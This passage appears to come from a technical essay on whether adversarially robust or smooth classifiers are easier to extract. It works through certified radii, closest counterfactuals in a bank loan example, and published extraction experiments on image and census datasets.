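A classifier is robust at an input if no small change to that input changes its class. Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes that cause the classifier to make errors. Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust by including such examples in its training. Smooth classifiers are often robust as well. If smoothness makes a model easier to extract, an owner who defends a model against adversarial examples could also make it easier to copy. Dissanayake and Dutta mention robustness only as a possible subject for future work.

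### The certified radius

Suppose a classifier gives the probability m(x) at an input x, and the probability has the Lipschitz constant γ. To reach the decision boundary, the probability has to change by |m(x) − 0.5|. It can change by at most γ per unit of distance, so the boundary must be at least this far away:

|m(x) − 0.5| / γ

This is a certified radius, a distance within which the predicted class provably cannot change. For the refused applicant at income 0.3 and debt 0.6, the probability is 0.12 and γ is 2.5, so the certified radius is 0.38/2.5 = 0.15. The boundary is 0.2 away. Applying the same argument to the logit, with 0 in place of 0.5, gives 2/10 = 0.2, which is exact because the bank's logit has the same slope everywhere.

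Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived a lower bound for each input on the change needed to alter its predicted class. Their training penalty, based on this analysis, improved robustness with little or no loss of predictive performance. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, calculated such bounds for large networks from the Lipschitz constant and the prediction margin, which is the gap between the predicted class's score and the next highest score.

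The margin matters as much as the Lipschitz constant. The table shows what happens to the same applicant when the bank multiplies its logit by a positive number.

| Logit multiplied by | Probability's distance from 0.5 | Probability's constant | Certified radius | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.25 | 0.199 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.381 | 2.5 | 0.152 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 25 | 0.020 | 0.2 |

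All three versions are equally robust because they have the same boundary. The steeper versions have smaller certified radii only because the probability levels off away from the boundary, so its steepest slope overstates its average slope. If the bank calculates the certified radius from the logit instead, it is 0.2 in every row.

A smaller constant therefore makes a model more robust only if the margin shrinks proportionally less than the constant does. In the earlier one-input classifier with logit w(x − 0.5), a stronger L2 penalty reduces w and shrinks the logit's margin in the same proportion. The boundary stays at 0.5, so the model becomes smoother but no more robust.

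### Counterfactuals as smallest perturbations

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change to an input that switches its class. The step from a refused applicant to the closest counterfactual is such a perturbation. Its length is the largest radius within which the bank's answer stays the same, so any certified radius is a lower bound on that length.

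A lender that returns closest counterfactuals therefore also reveals how robust its model is at each queried input. Making the model more robust for refused applicants also means they must make larger changes to be approved. If the bank moved its boundary from 0.2 to 0.3 away from the applicant above, the applicant would have to earn $18,000 more and owe $12,000 less, both 50% larger changes than before.

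The data limits how robust an owner can make a classifier. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* gives an upper bound on robustness and works it out for linear and quadratic classifiers. When the two classes are hard to tell apart, every classifier of these kinds with a low error rate is vulnerable to small perturbations. Moving the boundary away from refused applicants also brings it closer to approved ones.

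An attacker who receives no counterfactuals can create adversarial examples with the surrogate and send them to the target. Liang and colleagues found that this had little effect on fidelity against commercial services and sometimes lowered it. These examples lie near the surrogate's boundary, which may be far from the target's boundary if the surrogate is still inaccurate. Closest counterfactuals don't have this problem because they come from the target.

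### Reasons to expect easier extraction

If the closest counterfactual to a query is at distance r, the attacker learns the class of every input in a ball of radius r around the query (Dissanayake and Dutta, Corollary A.2). These balls are larger when the target model is more robust. Doubling r multiplies the ball's area by 4 with two features, and its volume by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, with ten.

The claim that this makes extraction easier is only an inference, and the factor of 1,024 overstates the benefit. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 0.4 still fills only about 0.03% of the input space, compared with about 0.00003% for a ball of radius 0.2. The balls of different queries can also overlap. They cover the inputs near the boundary least well, since each ball touches the boundary at its counterfactual and curves away elsewhere. The larger balls help most when many real applicants resemble the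 one queried.

Robustness can also help an attacker because, if it leaves fewer real records near the boundary, a less accurate copy of the boundary can still give high fidelity on those records. Suppose 99% of held-out records lie more than 0.05 from the target's boundary. A surrogate whose boundary is off by at most 0.05 then agrees with the target on at least 99% of the records. If only 90% of the records were that far from the boundary, the same surrogate error would guarantee a fidelity of only 90%. This argument applies to any attack, including one that uses only class labels. However, if adversarial training has only moved the boundary into a region with few records, the attacker gains no advantage on evenly spread inputs.

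When inputs are evenly spread, robustness limits the length of the boundary, and a shorter boundary takes fewer counterfactuals to cover. Suppose a target has two inputs and, for 90% of the points in the square, its answer is the same everywhere within 0.05 of the point. The strip within 0.05 of the boundary can then fill at most 10% of the square. Since that strip is about 0.1 wide, the boundary can be at most about 1 unit long, unless it bends so tightly that the strip overlaps itself. The bank's boundary, at 1.25, is too long to meet this standard.

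Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, reviewed how defences against one attack affect a model's exposure to others. They report that adversarially trained models are easier to extract, citing a single paper that did not investigate why. They conjecture that a robust model gives uniform predictions around each input, so a surrogate needs fewer queries. They did not test this conjecture, which is close to the argument about balls.

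The review by Duddu and colleagues also gives a reason to expect adversarial training to make extraction harder. Adversarial training needs a network with high capacity, meaning enough parameters to fit a complex boundary, and a target with more capacity is harder for a given surrogate to copy. Duddu and colleagues predict interactions from the factors that a defence and an attack have in common. Capacity is the only such factor they list for adversarial training and extraction, so their method would predict this effect. They acknowledge that the method has a few exceptions.

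### Extraction of adversarially trained image classifiers

Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, tested directly whether robust models are easier to extract. They used the Knockoff Nets attack, in which the attacker queries the target with images from an unrelated public collection and trains a surrogate on the probabilities the target returns. The attacker knows neither the target's architecture nor its training data.

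The targets classified images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the targets were 34-layer networks that Khaled and colleagues had fine-tuned after training on ImageNet. The surrogates had a different architecture, and the attacker's queries were shrunken ImageNet photographs. For MNIST, the target and surrogate were smaller networks, and the queries were pictures of clothing.

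To make the targets robust, Khaled and colleagues retrained them on the training set plus adversarial examples made from its images. They generated these examples with two methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several such steps while keeping the total change within a limit. The table gives the fidelity in per cent for SVHN.

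| Target | ε | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training | none | 57.50 | 72.01 | 84.84 |
| FGSM | 0.03 | 59.73 | 72.62 | 86.29 |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 61.42 | 76.79 | 86.92 |
| FGSM | 0.10 | 63.35 | 78.74 | 86.97 |
| FGSM | 0.15 | 61.85 | 76.03 | 84.62 |
| PGD | 0.03 | 59.73 | 72.62 | 85.17 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 63.37 | 75.59 | 87.37 |
| PGD | 0.10 | 65.83 | 76.76 | 86.28 |
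| PGD | 0.15 | 63.34 | 75.29 | 85.54 |

With 15,000 queries, all eight robust targets were easier to copy than the natural one, by 2 to 8 points. With 50,000 queries, the advantage was at most 2.5 points, and the target trained with FGSM at ε = 0.15 was slightly harder to copy than the natural one. Fidelity also did not rise steadily with ε, since it was lower at 0.15 than at 0.10 for both methods at every number of queries.

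Khaled and colleagues summarise their results as up to 1.2 times the fidelity of the natural model with less than 0.75 times the queries. The gains in the SVHN table are smaller, with a largest ratio of 65.83/57.50, or 1.14. Linear interpolation between the first two columns suggests that the attacker needs about 20,700 queries to reach 72% against the PGD target at 0.10, which is 17% fewer than the 25,000 needed against the natural target.

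Two rows of the table may also contain a copying error. The results and surrogate accuracies for FGSM and PGD at 0.03 are identical to two decimal places at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries, even though the targets' own accuracies and the results at 50,000 queries differ. The table doesn't report how much results vary between runs, so a gain of half a point may be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the agreement across all eight robust targets at 15,000 queries.

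The targets' accuracy does not explain the gain, since all nine scored between 96.1% and 96.5%. The amount of training data might explain it, because the robust targets were trained on additional images. Khaled and colleagues did not compare them with a target trained on the same number of extra images with random changes. More varied training data could produce a simpler boundary, whether or not the extra images are adversarial.

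Another possible explanation is that adversarial training changes the probabilities the surrogate learns from. If the target gives 60% to one digit and 30% to another, the surrogate learns more from that output than from a probability of almost 100% for the first. A target that gives less extreme probabilities for unrelated photographs could therefore be easier to copy even if its boundary were no simpler. Repeating the attack with only class labels would separate this effect from that of the boundary's shape. Khaled and colleagues measured no Lipschitz constants, so their experiment cannot show whether the robust targets were smoother.

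The results may also depend on the choice of target. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) reports that Knockoff Nets works well when both the target and the surrogate start from pre-trained networks, but less well when the target is trained from scratch with an architecture designed for its task. The SVHN and CIFAR-10 targets both started from a pre-trained network.

Khaled and colleagues also found that copies of robust targets resisted adversarial examples about as well as the targets did, and better than copies of natural targets. Someone who copied a robust model would therefore get some of its robustness without doing adversarial training. But Khaled and colleagues describe the test examples as crafted to fool the target, and examples crafted against the copy itself might fool it more often.

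### Mixed results on four datasets

A more recent test gives weaker support. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for measuring how defences affect other risks, and uses it to extract adversarially trained models on four datasets. The table gives the surrogates' fidelity in per cent, and the column headings give the size of the perturbations used in training. The results for undefended targets come from the paper's separate experiment on removing outliers.

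| Dataset | Undefended | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 99.1 | 95.3 | 96.4 | 97.0 | 98.3 |
| FMNIST, pictures of clothing | 92.9 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 95.8 | 96.2 |
| LFW, photographs of faces | 94.6 | 87.9 | 89.1 | 90.7 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5 | 83.9 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 86.8 |

On three of the datasets, fidelity rose with the strength of adversarial training, but on CIFAR-10 it fell by 5 points before rising again. Waheed and colleagues conclude that adversarial training may make extraction easier by producing more predictable boundaries, but they add that the effect could be an artefact of weak training.

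In 11 of the 16 cases, however, the surrogate's fidelity was lower for the robust target than for the undefended one. This comparison is rough because the undefended targets in the two experiments differ in accuracy by up to 2.7 points, but it does not support a general claim that robust targets are easier to copy. The attacker had a fairly consistent advantage against robust targets only on FMNIST.

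Some of the increases are also small. For another experiment in the same paper, Waheed and colleagues treat changes of less than 5 points as normal variation unless they state otherwise. The rises of 3.0 points on the census records and 3.7 points on FMNIST would fall within that range. Adversarial training worked well on the census records, where the robust target classified 79% of adversarial examples correctly at a perturbation size of 0.10, compared with 20% for the undefended target. Yet the robust target's fidelity of 98.3% was no higher than the undefended target's 99.1%.

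The largest increase, on LFW, may have occurred because the target put almost everyone in one class. At 0.10, the target's accuracy was 66%, compared with 83% without adversarial training, and the surrogate agreed with it 99.7% of the time. On CIFAR-10, even with the strongest adversarial training, the target classified only 19% of adversarial examples correctly, so the results on that dataset are weak evidence about robust models.

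Waheed and colleagues also report correct fidelity, which they define as how often the target and its copy are right when they agree. It fell on the image datasets as adversarial training became stronger, mostly because the target became less accurate and a faithful copy repeats its errors. The drop is therefore not evidence that the boundary became harder to copy.

None of these experiments used counterfactuals, so they do not test the argument about balls. A direct test would compare natural and robust targets that return closest counterfactuals and have the same accuracy and share of refusals. The experimenter would also need to measure the Lipschitz constants and the distances from the records to the boundary, since adversarial training can change one without the other.

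### Effects of other defences

Outlier removal is a useful comparison because it lowers a target's accuracy without making it robust. Waheed and colleagues removed up to 40% of the training records, starting with those that contributed least to correct predictions, and retrained the target. On CIFAR-10, the target's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 70.5%, but the surrogate's fidelity fell only from 86.5% to 83.6%. On the census records, accuracy fell by 7 points while fidelity stayed at about 99%. Lower accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily make a target easier or harder to copy.

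Duddu and colleagues report two other side effects of adversarial training. It becomes easier to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, because the model gives more distinct answers on records it has trained on. Accuracy also differs more between classes.

Adversarial training can also make a copy harder to identify. Some owners fingerprint a model by finding adversarial examples that fool both the model and any copy of it, but not independently trained models. Duddu and colleagues note that fingerprinting works less well if the original is robust. But adversarial training can also make false accusations of copying harder to fabricate.

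Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record, often reduces robustness. According to Duddu and colleagues, it tends to bring the decision boundary closer to the training records and make adversarial examples easier to find, although one study found that suitable settings can avoid this. Duddu and colleagues list its effect on extraction as unexplored.

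### Making a model rougher on purpose

If smooth targets are easier to copy, an owner might try to protect a model by making it less smooth. Whether this works depends on how the owner does it. For example, multiplying the logit by 8.7 would raise its Lipschitz constant from 10 to 87, but it would give no protection against an attacker who uses only classes and closest counterfactuals.

The bank could instead reach the same constant by adding a wave to the logit:

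logit = 6 × income − 8 × debt + 1 + 0.64 × sin(40π × income)

The boundary now rises and falls 20 times across the square, reaching 0.08 above and below the original line. Its length grows from 1.25 to about 6.5, so an attacker who wants to reproduce every wave needs several times as many counterfactuals.

But the attacker can achieve high fidelity without reproducing the waves. The wavy model and the original straight one differ on only about 5% of the square, so a surrogate too smooth to follow the waves could settle near the original line and have about 95% fidelity. If the original decisions were better, this surrogate would also be more accurate than the bank's model. To reduce the straight line's fidelity to 90%, the bank would have to change its decisions for 10% of evenly spread applicants.

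The wave also makes the model less robust. For the refused applicant at income 0.3 and debt 0.6, the nearest point on the boundary is now 0.14 away instead of 0.2, so that applicant could cheat the bank with a smaller false statement about income and debt.

The bank's advice becomes less reliable too. The applicant's closest counterfactual is now near income 0.36 and debt 0.48, at the tip of one of the waves. If the applicant follows the advice but earns $2,500 more than it suggests, the bank refuses the loan, because the boundary is much lower at that income. The applicant could reasonably complain about being refused for earning more. Retraining could also move the waves, so that last month's advice no longer leads to approval. Black and colleagues linked this kind of instability to a model's local Lipschitz continuity.

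An owner of a neural network would be more likely to make it rougher by weakening the regularisation, which can lead to overfitting. Duddu and colleagues report that extraction is less successful against overfitted targets, because the target gives worse labels and these make the surrogate less accurate. This protects the owner only by making the original less accurate too. The surrogate may also still have high fidelity, matching the target's predictions closely despite its low accuracy.

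Duddu and colleagues report that overfitting also makes it easier for outsiders to determine whose records were in the training data. A lender that overfits its model to keep it secret could therefore expose the past borrowers whose records it used for training.
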